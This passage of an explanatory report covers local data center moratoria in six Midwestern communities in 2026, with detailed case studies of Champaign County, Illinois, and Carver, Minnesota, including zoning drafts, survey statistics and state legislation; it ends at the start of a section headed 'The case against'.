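# Data center pauses in six Midwestern communities, April 2026

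## What a data center pause is and how a local government adopts one

A data center moratorium, or pause, is a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications to build data centers. American cities, counties and townships use these pauses, mostly for six months to a year, to allow time to write permanent rules. In April 2026, six local governments in Illinois, Minnesota, Ohio and Michigan voted on or debated a pause. Three adopted a one-year pause that month, and the other three were still deciding at the end of April.

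| Government | State | April 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champaign County | Illinois | Board adopted a one-year pause | Pause due to run until spring 2027 |
| Carver | Minnesota | Council adopted a one-year pause | Pause due to run until spring 2027 |
| Ravenna | Ohio | Council adopted a one-year pause | Pause due to run until spring 2027 |
| Lowell Township | Michigan | Board took up a pause, no decision | No pause; board rejected it in May |
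| Lansing | Michigan | Council still deciding | Council had since adopted a six-month pause |
| Minneapolis | Minnesota | Two members gave notice of a pause; council postponed the discussion | A six-month pause had expired without new rules |

### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers with their power supply and cooling. The servers use about 60% of the electricity, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, which summarizes a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Storage and networking equipment use about 5% each. Cooling uses 7% to 30%, depending on the building's efficiency.

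People in the industry and in local government describe a data center's size in megawatts (MW), a unit of power that here means the electricity it can draw at one moment. A 24 MW data center that runs at full load for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 24 × 8,760 = 210,240 megawatt-hours of energy. The average American home used 10,457 kilowatt-hours, or about 10.5 megawatt-hours, in 2024, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The data center therefore uses as much electricity in a year as roughly 20,000 homes.

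Household comparisons depend on how much electricity each home is assumed to use. The IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* equates a 100 MW site with 100,000 households, which implies at most 8.76 megawatt-hours per household. The same site matches about 83,000 homes at average US household use. Full load is also an upper limit on what a site uses. Operators add servers gradually and often request a larger grid connection than they need at first, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The megawatts in an application may therefore overstate what the building uses in its early years.

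Data centers long predate the AI boom. Many companies run one for their own records, and colocation firms rent out server space to many customers at once. A hyperscale data center is a very large one built for a single big cloud or AI company. No single legal threshold defines it. The IEA gives 10 to 25 MW for a conventional data center and 100 MW or more for a hyperscale site focused on AI. New York State's pause on hyperscale data centers, which Governor Kathy Hochul ordered in July 2026, starts at 50 MW (Jackson and Bernard 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). Starke County, Indiana, set its threshold for a "Hyperscale Data Center Project" at 5,000 square feet, which is smaller than many supermarkets.

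AI has changed the equipment inside data centers as well as the size of the buildings. Between 2020 and 2025 the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold, and the IEA expects a further fourfold rise by 2027. A single rack the size of a large refrigerator could then have the peak power demand of 65 households. It can weigh more than a pickup truck and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Its load can also swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second. An older server room could sit in an office basement without the neighbors noticing, but planners have to deal with the substation, heavy cooling equipment and backup generators that a campus full of these racks needs.

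### Why a silent zoning ordinance is a problem

A zoning ordinance is the local law that sets which uses are allowed on which land and under what conditions. It divides land into districts, such as residential, commercial and industrial, and lists the uses allowed in each. Some uses are allowed by right, meaning that an owner who meets the written standards can expect approval. Others are allowed only case by case, subject to conditions, and require a conditional use permit. An owner whose district does not allow the project can ask for a rezoning, a change in the parcel's zoning category.

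If a zoning ordinance does not mention data centers, planning staff may have to treat one proposed in an industrial district as the nearest listed use, perhaps a warehouse or light industry. If the district allows warehouses by right, the company only has to meet the warehouse standards, which were not written to address round-the-clock cooling noise, diesel generators or demand on the grid. Officials who dislike the project then have no written standard for refusing it. They have more discretion if the project needs a rezoning or a conditional use permit, because those require their approval.

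Data centers fit poorly into zoning categories such as warehouse, office, and light industry. In *Moratorium Nation*, a survey of local pauses on data centers and energy projects, Bommarito (2026) notes that a hyperscale building may cover 250,000 square feet and use up to 50 times as much electricity per square foot as a typical commercial building, yet employ only 50 to 150 permanent workers. He calls this gap in the zoning categories the most common reason for adopting a pause, though only 34.5% of the 348 moratorium texts he analyzed state it outright. Applications can also be unclear about the proposed use. Jackson and Bernard cite guidance from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, that warns local officials to look out for data center applications under vague descriptions such as "light industrial."

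Sangamon County, Illinois, an hour from Champaign County, approved a $500 million data center in April 2026. Lori McKiernan of the nonprofit Sustainable Springfield, who opposed the project, complained that the county's zoning code was not written for data centers and that developers were taking advantage of places with weak zoning, according to Bottar's *As people protest data centers across the Heartland, lawmakers rush to regulate*. But Tony DelGiorno, a county board member, also said afterward that the board needed to look at how its code would apply to a second proposed data center.

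Residents often ask why officials cannot ban data centers. Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association says it is a common misconception that a municipality can ban them (Michigan Public, *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking*). Champaign County officials have warned that a ban could expose the county to a developer's lawsuit (IPM Newsroom, *Champaign County officials say they can't ban data centers*, 2026).

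Writing better rules takes months, and the old ordinance still applies in the meantime. A developer who hears that stricter noise limits are coming has a strong reason to file first and ask for a decision under the existing rules. A pause does not limit noise or water use by itself, but it gives the local government time to adopt new rules before it has to decide on the next application. A pause can also come too late. When Lyon Township, Michigan, adopted a 180-day pause in May 2026, it had already approved Project Flex, a data center campus of 1.8 million square feet, which the pause did not affect.

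### From proposal to expiry

A pause usually begins with a proposal from a board member, the planning staff or the local government's attorney. Often the government has just received an application for a hyperscale data center, or residents have heard that one is coming. Some governments act earlier. Moratorium Nation's *Minnesota Moratoria* (2026), part of the website for Bommarito's dataset, lists no active data center proposal in Carver when its council voted on a pause.

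The draft then typically goes to a committee or planning commission, which hears from the attorney and settles the wording. A public hearing follows, and most states require a newspaper notice 10 to 30 days beforehand. The governing body then votes. In most states it must act by ordinance, the same kind of law as the zoning it is suspending, though Georgia's local governments commonly use a simple resolution. The order and number of meetings vary from place to place, and an emergency procedure can shorten the schedule. Bommarito finds that adoption is usually quick, often within a single cycle of meetings.

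The next step, working out where and how data centers can be built, is the slow one. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who advises Michigan municipalities on these pauses, told Michigan Public that communities first return to their master plan, the long-range document that sets out land use goals, to see where, if anywhere, a data center could fit. They then revise the zoning text, choosing districts for different sizes of data center and setting standards for each. They also study water use, electric capacity and noise during this process. Champaign County gave this work to a new task force. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials spend the time gathering data and working with residents and industry, and the record so far supports this.

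In Georgia, where the current wave started early, at least two local governments have already replaced their pauses with permanent rules. Social Circle adopted a 90-day pause in September 2025, extended it once, and in January 2026 replaced it with a permanent requirement for a special use permit (another name for a conditional use permit). Coweta County replaced its 180-day pause with a permanent data center ordinance. Douglas County and Troup County also adopted 90-day pauses in 2025, but Bommarito found no replacement rules for either.

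A government can extend its pause if staff need more time. DeKalb County, also in Georgia, adopted a 100-day pause in July 2025 and had extended it to June 2026 by the time of Bommarito's survey. *Bloomington extends data center moratorium by 2 years* (Seils, 2026) reports that the council of Bloomington, Illinois, voted unanimously in November 2026 to add two years to its pause while its rules were still in draft. Each extension also strengthens a developer's argument that the pause has become a ban.

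### What the drafters have to decide

Pauses can differ widely in effect because drafters have to choose the length, the size threshold, the area covered, the treatment of pending applications, the exemptions, and what would end the pause early. The percentages below come from the 348 texts that Bommarito analyzed, about 83% of them aimed at data centers. The percentages are rough because, as he concedes, his method probably missed one standard clause in many of the texts, and it may have missed other clauses.

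The length of the pause gets the most attention at meetings. Among the 154 texts that set a definite number of days, the median was 365, and the middle half ranged from 182 to 365. In *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part. Patterson thinks even six months to a year might be a "pretty tight timeline" for a real set of rules. A few governments have adopted much longer pauses, including Manitowoc County, Wisconsin, which adopted 18 months in April 2026, and Huron County, Michigan, which adopted three years in May.

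The size threshold probably matters more. Clay County, North Carolina, set its threshold at 2 MW and Bloomington at 5 MW. Eagan, Minnesota, chose 20 MW, but its pause also covers smaller data centers within 500 feet of residential land. The 24 MW data center in the earlier example would fall under all three pauses but not New York's, which starts at 50 MW. A threshold exempts the server room in a hospital or a school, but it also lets a developer avoid the pause by building just under the limit, such as 4,999 square feet where the limit is 5,000. About 59% of the texts don't define the use they halt, so a company could argue that its "server farm" is something else.

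More than half of the texts (57.5%) cover the whole jurisdiction, and hardly any single out particular zoning districts. For a county, however, the whole jurisdiction may mean only the land outside its cities, because the county cannot bind the cities. No local pause applies outside the jurisdiction that adopts it, so a developer can go to a neighboring one. Kate Stoll of the American Association for the Advancement of Science told Bottar about county commissioners who tried to slow a developer down, but the developer signed a deal with the county next door. The commissioners "got the externalities without the benefits," Stoll said. She did not name the county, so the story is hard to check.

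Only 7.2% of the texts include a rule for applications that are already pending. Oldham County, Kentucky, let earlier filings go forward, but DeKalb County barred staff from accepting new applications and from granting or denying permits. Omitting this rule is a poor choice, because a company with a pending application is the most likely to sue.

Exemptions are more common, but appear in only 22.7% of the texts. The most common ones cover projects that already have approval and data centers that are already running. Lordstown, Ohio, also exempted government server rooms and any server room under 500 square feet. Eagan allows improvements to existing data centers as long as they do not raise the site's power use above 9 MW.

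Finally, a pause can end before its scheduled end date. In 13.5% of the texts, it lapses on a fixed date or when permanent rules take effect, whichever comes first. Carver's one-year pause also ends early if the council repeals it or replaces it with a zoning ordinance. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day pause after less than five weeks, once it had adopted a new zoning district for data center projects. By contrast, 7.8% of the texts have no end date.

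### How common pauses were by April 2026

Bommarito's inventory, current to April 2026, lists 222 moratoria in 30 states. About 207 cover data centers, and the rest halt only other projects, such as solar farms and battery storage. The paper's abstract overstates the total by describing all 222 as enacted. The project's website, Moratorium Nation (2026), lists 148 as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as expired, replaced, or rescinded. The inventory includes Minneapolis, although its council had not yet voted on a moratorium. Somewhat fewer than 150 data center pauses were probably in force that month.

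The growth was recent. Of the 213 entries with a date, 59 were from 2025 and 130 were from the first four months of 2026. Ohio had 35 entries and Michigan had 34, so Ravenna, Lansing and Lowell Township could draw on many examples in their own states. Illinois had five and Minnesota had four.

Other trackers give different totals, largely because they count different things. *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* (Morales, 2026) cites one that counted 8 moratoria in May 2025 and 78 a year later. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a pause or a permanent ban, and adds that the true number is probably higher. By October 2026, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026)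 put the national total at nearly 500, including permanent bans.

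## Champaign County, Illinois: from twelve months to nine and back

Champaign County, in east-central Illinois, includes the cities of Champaign and Urbana, the main campus of the University of Illinois and a lot of farmland. On April 23, 2026, its board adopted a twelve-month pause on large data centers, though no developer had applied to build one. Two weeks earlier, a committee had cut the proposed pause to nine months. More than a hundred people came to the final meeting, most of them to ask for the full year.

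### The inquiries behind the pause

Companies had been asking about land in the county for almost a year before the vote. The earliest that officials have named is ABEI Energy, a Spanish power producer, which contacted the county on May 7, 2025, about a data center site outside the village of Tolono. *Data center companies have approached Champaign County for projects in Sidney, Tolono* (Bottar, 2026) attributes that date to John Hall, the county's director of planning and zoning, who said a few more conversations followed. In December 2025 board chair Jennifer Locke and other board members met Clean Cloud Energy, a company that scouts possible sites. Locke later said she took the meeting as a "warning," according to *Champaign County residents share concerns about data centers* (IPM Newsroom, 2026).

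The inquiry that worried residents most involved roughly 300 acres near Rising Road, on the southwestern side of Champaign. In April, Hall called it a serious proposal but would not name the company unless it applied, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign County put brakes on “mystery” data centers* (2026). He said he had not signed a nondisclosure agreement.

By the summer, officials were playing down the contact. Board member Aaron Esry told residents in July that the company had "touched base one time" with five board members and had not been in contact since, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *While officials debate data center regulations, residents want to know* (2026). Emily Rodriguez, the board's vice chair, described a meeting with a data center builder who wanted to get a sense of the county and proposed nothing specific. Both may have been describing the December meeting with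 Clean Cloud Energy, but neither named the company.

The 300 acres in the tentative inquiry far exceeded the size of the county's existing data centers. Hall said in February that Colocation Plus's three data centers in Champaign and Rantoul were no more than 2,000 square feet each. The university's National Petascale Computing Facility, a research data center, is about 88,000 square feet, or two acres.

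### From the February vote to April 23

In early February, county officials proposed three measures, according to the television station WAND: a public hearing on a yearlong pause, another on zoning rules for large data centers, and a task force to refine those rules. The board voted unanimously on February 19 to create the task force, which could start work immediately. The pause took longer because it had to go through the Zoning Board of Appeals, which holds hearings on zoning changes, and then the county board's Environment and Land Use Committee before the full board could adopt it. The February vote started that process but did not stop any applications.

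IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County takes first step towards a one-year data center moratorium* (2026) reports that dozens of residents spoke for the pause at the zoning board's hearing. Andrew Rehn, a task force member and the director of climate policy at the environmental group Prairie Rivers Network, pointed to two data centers near Joliet. He said each would draw 1,800 MW, more than ten times as much as the largest one operating in Illinois. He equated that with the power used by 1.8 million homes, which assumes one kilowatt per home. At average US household use, it would supply about 1.5 million.

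Several union leaders sent letters opposing a one-year pause. Jordan Mueller of Local 601 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) wrote that the pause would jeopardize thousands of jobs and millions in tax revenue. The zoning board backed the one-year pause anyway.

On April 9 the Environment and Land Use Committee cut the pause to nine months, as a compromise with proposals for six. According to Mahomet Daily's *Champaign County Board Places Yearlong Halt on Large Data Centers*, the committee reasoned that nine months would still give staff and the task force enough time and would signal that the county remained open to investment. Task force members who were not on the county board had no say in the decision.

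The full board voted twice at its April 23 meeting, after nearly two hours of public comment. Rodriguez moved an amendment to restore the twelve months, which passed despite opposition from some members who preferred nine. CU-CitizenAccess reported the split but gave no count. The board then approved the amended pause unanimously.

### The argument over three months

Rodriguez said her biggest reason for restoring the twelve-month pause was that staff lacked the capacity to finish in nine months, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board approves 1-year data center moratorium* (2026). Hall's department had to turn the task force's discussions into zoning text while continuing its ordinary work, and the text would then need to go through the same committees as the pause.

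Other supporters wanted to wait for the state. Illinois lawmakers were considering the POWER Act, a bill to regulate the energy and water use of hyperscale data centers, and several residents thought a year would give legislators time to pass it. Rehn said that knowing what happened to the bill would help the county decide its own approach.

Amy Young, an Urbana resident who serves on the task force, said a shorter pause could lead to fights with developers and called twelve months of due diligence "our legal insurance policy." A record of careful study would help the county defend its rules, but three idle months would add nothing to that record and would give a developer another complaint.

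Two building trades leaders supported a nine-month pause that evening. Krissy Webber, business manager of Roofers Local 97, called nine months reasonable and said it was enough time to bring in expertise and write clear policies. "At some point, more time doesn't mean better policy," she said. Kevin Sage, a task force member who heads the East Central Illinois Building and Construction Trades Council, responded to residents who had dismissed construction jobs as temporary. He said that every job in his industry is temporary and that he had never had a permanent one as a pipefitter.

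Rehn replied to Webber's point that if the county finished its rules in nine months, the pause would end then, because it lasts only until the ordinance is final. By that reasoning, the extra three months would delay a developer only if the county needed them. That is mostly right, and it makes twelve months the safer choice for a county that doubts its own schedule. But a later deadline takes some pressure off the people drafting the rules, and work of this kind tends to fill the time available.

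### What the pause covers

The pause applies to new data centers with at least 10,000 square feet of processing area, five times the size of a Colocation Plus site. The county's later draft ordinance counts the area of any building used principally for collecting, storing, processing or distributing data. Hall told WAND that a new hyperscale data center could easily have 50,000 square feet of processing area. Projects below the threshold can go ahead, and existing data centers of any size can keep running.

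Floor area is a rough stand-in for what worries residents, because a small building full of dense AI servers can put a heavy load on the local grid. The task force evidently saw this problem and added a second test, in megawatts, to its draft.

The pause also covers only unincorporated land, meaning land outside any city or village, so it may not apply to the 300-acre site that prompted it. CU-CitizenAccess described the site as near Champaign in one article and within the city in others.

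### The draft ordinance of July 29

The task force first met on March 23, with Rodriguez as chair and Esry as vice chair. It took much of its material from Aurora, a city west of Chicago that adopted strict data center rules in March 2026 after a 180-day pause. Aurora's mayor, John Laesch, joined the May 4 meeting by video.

Unlike Aurora, Champaign County does not have home rule, which lets some local governments legislate without specific permission from the state. *Champaign County seeking legal counsel to regulate data centers* (CU-CitizenAccess, 2026) reports that County Executive Michelle Jett warned members that they had no authority to copy large parts of Aurora's ordinance. Aurora can fine a data center $1,000 to $5,000 a day for each violation, while the county can seek at most $500, which only a court can impose. Jett said large data centers would laugh at such amounts. In early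 July, the task force was still waiting for a written opinion from the State's Attorney's Office on what the county could enforce.

The fullest public version of the rules is Champaign County's *Data Center Task Force DRAFT Text Amendment* (2026), dated July 29. It defines a "big data center" as any facility with at least 10,000 square feet of processing area or a power rating above a number of megawatts that the draft leaves blank. The power test would cover small buildings packed with AI servers if that number is low, but would have almost no effect if it is high.

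The draft would allow a big data center in three zoning districts: AG-2 Agriculture, B-4 General Business and I-1 Light Industry. It would always need a special use permit from the county board. The draft sets no maximum lot size, even on the best farmland, and no fixed height limit. Equipment and structures must be at least 1,000 feet from the nearest home or other main building on neighboring property, and rooftop chillers at least 1,500 feet. The owner of that building can sign a waiver that reduces the distance.

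Task force members had already argued about the 1,000-foot distance on July 13. Young said low-frequency noise could travel more than a mile. Sage, who had argued for the shorter pause, agreed with her that 1,000 feet did not seem far enough. The July 29 draft kept the distance but allowed the board to require a greater distance where noise made it necessary.

It also included Rehn's suggestion that independent testing follow each phase of construction, because developers often build large campuses in stages. The developer would pay $60,000 per phase toward a noise study and another $60,000 toward a vibration study, and the county would choose the consultants. If the noise study showed a breach, the operator would have to apply for an amended permit with the changes needed to comply. The task force was still working on the noise limit in August.

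Operators could run diesel generators only for tests and during real power outages. They could test no more than two at a time, on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Rooftop generators would be illegal.

The water clauses are among the firmest in the draft. A data center that cools its equipment with groundwater or a public water supply would have to use a closed loop, which circulates the same water repeatedly, and could not use evaporative chillers. Its drinking-quality water use could not exceed 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by its computing equipment. For 100 MW of equipment running all year, the limit works out as follows:

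100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.2 liters = 175 million liters a year

That is about 127,000 gallons a day. The draft's limit is a ratio with no cap on the total, so a campus ten times as large could use ten times as much. But the board could ask a hydrogeologist to estimate the effect on neighboring wells, and each operator would have to report its water use annually.

The draft weakens its energy requirement by letting developers meet it without adding clean power. They could install either on-site renewable generation equal to some share of peak demand, a figure the draft also leaves blank, or batteries able to supply half of peak demand for 15 minutes. For a data center with a 100 MW peak, the batteries would need to hold 12.5 megawatt-hours, about as much as the site uses in seven and a half minutes at full load. Such batteries could help steady the grid during an emergency.

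Rehn had wanted something closer to the POWER Act, under which data centers would bring their own new clean energy, generated on or off site. Hall told the June 22 meeting that people at the Farm Bureau feared such a rule would cover more prime farmland with solar panels. The task force also discussed a ban on nuclear power that day and kept it in the working draft. A developer could ask the county to waive the ban or any other requirement in the ordinance.

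Applicants would also have to pay for a report by an outside consultant with at least 20 years' experience in the power industry. The consultant would assess whether the local network could carry the load and whether other customers' rates were likely to rise. The draft sets no threshold for an unacceptable rate increase, so the county board would decide.

The wildlife clause is the vaguest. Developers must avoid harm to wildlife and, if necessary, mitigate it "to a sustainable level of mortality." The draft does not define that level or name anyone to measure it. A separate clause requires applicants to consult the state's endangered species program.

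Some of the text clearly comes from the county's solar farm rules. One clause requires a new permit if the operator adds "solar conversion devices," and another requires a complaint hotline before construction begins on the "PV solar farm." These are easy to fix. A more serious problem is that a special use permit would expire only after ten years if the developer never took out a construction permit, so a company could win approval in 2027 and start building in 2036.

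### What residents said on August 31

The task force used its whole August 31 meeting for public comment, and dozens of people came. Most speakers thought the draft was too weak. Rodriguez told them again that the county had no legal authority to ban data centers, so the argument was about how strict the rules could be.

Amanda Pankau of Prairie Rivers Network, Rehn's own organization, criticized the wildlife clause. IPM Newsroom quotes her asking what information the county would use to decide what level of mortality was sustainable. She proposed that each applicant submit a habitat plan showing what it had done to avoid and reduce harm. Her objection is sound, and a developer's lawyer might raise it too. If the county refused a permit under a standard nobody could measure, it would struggle to explain what the applicant should have done differently.

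Gabriella DalSanto, a student at the University of Illinois, said the draft had "gaping holes" that corporations would exploit and asked the task force not to approve it as it stood. George Hardebeck, another resident, expected applicants to put profits first unless the rules were more restrictive. Both complaints are less specific than Pankau's, but parts of the draft support them. It leaves the megawatt figure blank, and its battery option would let a developer avoid building any renewable energy on the site.

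### Mahomet ends its talks

The county's pause could not stop a data center within the village of Mahomet, northwest of Champaign. Village officials had been talking since at least January to Clean Cloud Energy, the company that met county board members in December 2025. At the April 23 meeting, a speaker said her husband, a farmer, had received notice of a 313-acre data center proposed in Mahomet.

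On October 5, Village President Jason Tompkins announced the end of Mahomet's talks with a data center developer, which the pause could not stop. The village said residents' questions and concerns had played a "significant role" (Bottar, 2026, *Mahomet ends talks with data center developer after community backlash*). Officials still want to attract commercial development, but they said data centers did not fit the village's priorities.

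Some residents wanted the county to have more power of its own. In August, a bipartisan group of county board members blocked an effort to put home rule on the November ballot, saying they did not have enough information to decide.

### The October resolution on tax breaks

On October 13 the county board voted unanimously to stop offering financial help to hyperscale data centers. The resolution bars the county from negotiating property tax abatements, which temporarily reduce an owner's tax bill, or agreements that replace property tax with a negotiated payment. It also rules out "any other concession." John Farney, a Republican member, urged other local governments to copy the text, and Stephanie Fortado, a Democrat, called it a blueprint for them, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board passes resolution prohibiting tax breaks for data centers* (2026).

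The resolution governs only the county's share of the property tax bill. Cities, villages and other local taxing bodies can still make their own deals, and the policy would have its full effect only if they copied it. The resolution is also a statement of policy, which a later board could reverse by a simple vote.

The resolution says that no company had reached out to the county board about building a hyperscale data center in the county, but five days earlier Hall had publicly said that ABEI Energy and Nodiac had approached his department. Nodiac, a Denver developer, asked about a site outside the village of Sidney on August 28 and September 3, while the pause was in force. Locke and Esry both said that board members had met with at least one company.

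The board most likely meant formal proposals. Hall said that neither ABEI nor Nodiac had applied and that he did not know how serious they were. Esry had said in July that the planning department had no applications, and Locke said in September that there were no requests or proposals. It is also possible that no company had described its project to the board as hyperscale, though 300 acres is hard to explain otherwise. Taken literally, the sentence in the resolution is misleading, because companies had made inquiries before and during the pause, though none had applied.

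### The POWER Act and the state's tax incentives

The state could do much of what the task force could not. Rodriguez gave the example of making data centers pay for their own energy and infrastructure, which she said counties would struggle to enforce. The POWER Act addresses this and other issues. The synopsis of the Senate version, in Illinois General Assembly's *SB4016* (2026), includes studies of a project's cumulative environmental impact, agreements on benefits for the surrounding community, a ban on nondisclosure agreements, and annual fees based on peak power demand.

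Lawmakers introduced the bill in February but did not pass it in the spring session. Representative Robyn Gabel, its House sponsor, said the feeling by mid-May was that "we weren't quite ready," and that big measures usually take more than a year (Route Fifty, *Illinois is 'not quite ready' to pass data center regulations*, 2026). Supporters then turned to the fall veto session, when legislators return mainly to consider bills the governor has vetoed. Governor JB Pritzker said in October that he expected a data center bill to be ready by that session. On November 6, Talamonti reported in *House leader ‘hoping’ to pass data center bill in January* (2026) that the House majority leader thought early January more likely.

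*Data center inaction* (Doughterty, 2026) reports that the negotiations broke down during the veto session, though the parties planned to keep talking. Senator Ram Villivalam, a sponsor of the POWER Act, was also sponsoring a narrower measure that environmental advocates called a "skinny" data center bill. *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026) reports that by December 4 the POWER Act had one chance left, the lame duck session in January, which is the outgoing legislature's last meeting before newly elected members take their seats.

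Pritzker moved sooner on tax incentives. Since 2019 Illinois had given state tax exemptions to qualifying data centers, and by the end of 2024 the program covered 27 of them, with estimated benefits of nearly $1 billion. In his budget address of February 18, Pritzker asked for a two-year pause in the program, as Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker to Halt Data Center Tax Perks as Power Bills Soar* (2026) reports. The legislature did not act on the request, but some local coverage in April wrongly said he had already paused the program in February.

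On June 5 Governor Pritzker unilaterally told the state's commerce department to stop processing new data center tax break agreements from July 1. The IBEW objected that "no governor is a king" (Miller, 2026, *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements*). Agreements made before July 1 remain valid (Kapos, 2026, *Pritzker hits pause on Illinois data center subsidies*). A developer arriving in Champaign County after October 13 could therefore expect neither a new state incentive agreement nor a county abatement, although a village could still offer its own abatement.

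### What has to happen before April 2027

The task force must still send the draft ordinance to the Environment and Land Use Committee, which forwards it to the Zoning Board of Appeals for a formal public hearing. The draft then returns to the committee for a recommendation before the full board votes. In August, Prairie Rivers Network's *Next Champaign County data center task force meeting needs your input* (2026) set out the fastest possible schedule. If the task force finished on September 21, the committee could take up the draft on October 8 and the ordinance could reach the full board on November 10.

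The county missed the first committee date in that schedule, and on October 14 IPM Newsroom reported that the task force was still developing the ordinance. The pause was still in force in early December and was due to expire in mid-April 2027. The process takes at least about five weeks from the first committee meeting to the board's vote, so the committee would need to receive the draft by about mid-March. A long hearing or a second round of changes could push the vote past the expiry date. If the board neither adopts the ordinance nor extends the pause in time, a company could apply for a large data center under the old zoning rules. Locke, the chair who took that first meeting as a warning, planned to leave the board in November and so would not take part in the decision.

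The delay has mostly proved the members who voted for twelve months right. A nine-month pause would have expired around January 23, 2027, within weeks of the legislature's last chance to pass the POWER Act. The county would have had almost no time to adapt its rules to a new state law, or to strengthen them if the bill failed.

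## Carver, Minnesota: a unanimous pause with no project on the table

Carver is a small city on the Minnesota River, southwest of Minneapolis. On April 6, 2026, its council voted unanimously to bar data center construction for up to a year. Nobody had proposed a data center in Carver, whereas companies had been asking about land in Champaign County. Erin Smith, the city's community development director, told the council that no parcel inside the city limits was large enough for one. She was concerned about land that Carver might annex later and about the city's zoning code, which did not mention data centers.

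### What the council adopted

The pause, Ordinance 01-2026, is an interim ordinance, which Minnesota cities use to freeze a type of development while they study new land-use rules. It lasts one year from the ordinance's effective date, according to Moratorium Nation, so it should expire in April 2027 or soon after. Mayor Courtney Johnson had told residents in a column, *Carver to Consider Data Center Moratorium* (2026), that the pause could last no longer than a year.

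The fullest account of the meeting, *Carver Adopts Data Center Moratorium* from the volunteer-run local news site CCLN, describes a halt on building data centers anywhere in the city. It gives no size threshold or exemptions, so the pause presumably covers small data centers too. Some Minnesota cities chose narrower terms. The draft in Waite Park, near St. Cloud, barred the city from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centers in its industrial districts, according to KNSI's *Waite Park Council to Hear Public Input Tonight on Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A Carver company that wanted a large server room for its own records would need to know whether the city counted the room as a data center.

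According to FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers*, the stated purpose of the pause was to study how data centers affect the surrounding "natural and built environment." Staff would then recommend zoning rules and standards for water systems and noise. Moratorium Nation adds that an outside consultant and the city's Planning Commission would take part in the study.

### Why Carver acted without an application

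Smith told the council that data centers were "a pretty hot topic in Minnesota." Smith explained that companies look there because the state has available land, groundwater, utilities and tax incentives, and its cold climate reduces the need for cooling.

She then discussed the properties along Carver's border, which could fit a data center and might eventually join the city. If Carver annexed a large tract before spring 2027, the pause would cover it, but after that only permanent rules would. The study therefore matters more than the pause for the land that worried Smith most.

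The pause offers more immediate protection against a small data center. In Inver Grove Heights, a suburb south of St. Paul, a developer proposed a data center of roughly 55,000 square feet, using up to 5 MW, on a former business site, according to Hoodline's *Inver Grove Heights Slams Brakes on Data Center Plan* (2026). A single-story building that size would cover about an acre and a quarter. Carver probably has commercial or industrial parcels that could hold it, even if none could hold a hyperscale campus. Smith warned that because the zoning code doesn't mention data centers, it could allow one if the city did nothing.

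Carver also could not rely on the state to write rules for data centers. At a rally in February, State Senator Jen McEwen of Duluth promoted a two-year statewide pause on new data centers. KLFD's *Unions, industry halted new regulations on data centers* reports that bills to add oversight never gained momentum before lawmakers adjourned.

Council member Kristy Conrade asked whether the city could ban data centers if it found them harmful. City Attorney Dave Anderson said a ban was possible but would need care, because an ordinance cannot be "arbitrary and capricious." He said the city could not prohibit data centers while allowing very similar industrial uses. He also warned that if Carver rejected a future proposal, a company with "unlimited resources" might sue to make an example of the city. Carver therefore had, at least in theory, an option that officials in Champaign County had ruled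 out altogether.

### The case for pausing early

No developer had designed a building for Carver or paid for an application under the old rules, so the pause did not disrupt any company's plans. Inver Grove Heights, by contrast, had an active project, and its council split 3-2 over a pause in May, as CBS News' *Inver Grove Heights officials approve 1-year moratorium on data centers* reports. By September the council had exempted that project, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights exempts data center project from city moratorium* (2026).

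Acting early still leaves some legal risk. Eagan, another Twin Cities suburb, adopted its pause in February, and a data center owner sued the city in June. Anderson's warning about similar industrial uses would also apply to any permanent rules Carver writes. But a developer would find it harder to argue that the city had written those rules to stop one company.

The other advantage is time for study. Smith called the pause "proactive" and said she wanted to balance economic development against the long-term effects on the environment, land use and public trust. She expected emotions to keep running high. Residents and officials can discuss noise limits more calmly before they know whose land is involved and which company wants it. Waite Park's staff made a similar case for their proposed pause, which would give them up to 12 months to draft regulations before any developer came forward.

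Like Carver, many local governments have restricted data centers with no recorded project in their county. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 445 counties where a local government had adopted a restriction by October 2026, and lists no data center project in 256 of them (57.5%). That figure probably overstates how many acted on a purely hypothetical risk. Champaign County, for example, would likely count as having no project, even though companies had approached officials about several sites. About 27% of counties with a recorded project had adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of counties without one.

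Miklian also examined whether early restrictions coincide with less construction. Builders had started on 16% of the 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, and on 47% of the 788 other projects. Much of that gap reflects timing, because companies had announced 86 of the 110 only in 2026. After he adjusted for announcement month and project size, the gap fell to 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2 points more, so the data are compatible with no effect.

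The gap was about 20 points for the 39 projects in counties that adopted a restriction before any recorded opposition, and only one of those projects had started. This is the best statistical support for acting before opposition begins, but it is weak evidence about Carver. Companies had announced all 39 projects by the time the county acted or soon afterward, so the restrictions may have covered real plans. Some projects may also have failed for other reasons, since ten of the 24 cancelled projects among the full 110 had a recorded cancellation date before the first restriction. Only nine counties in the inventory had their first recorded project after they adopted a restriction, too few to show whether a pause like Carver's keeps developers away.

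### The case against

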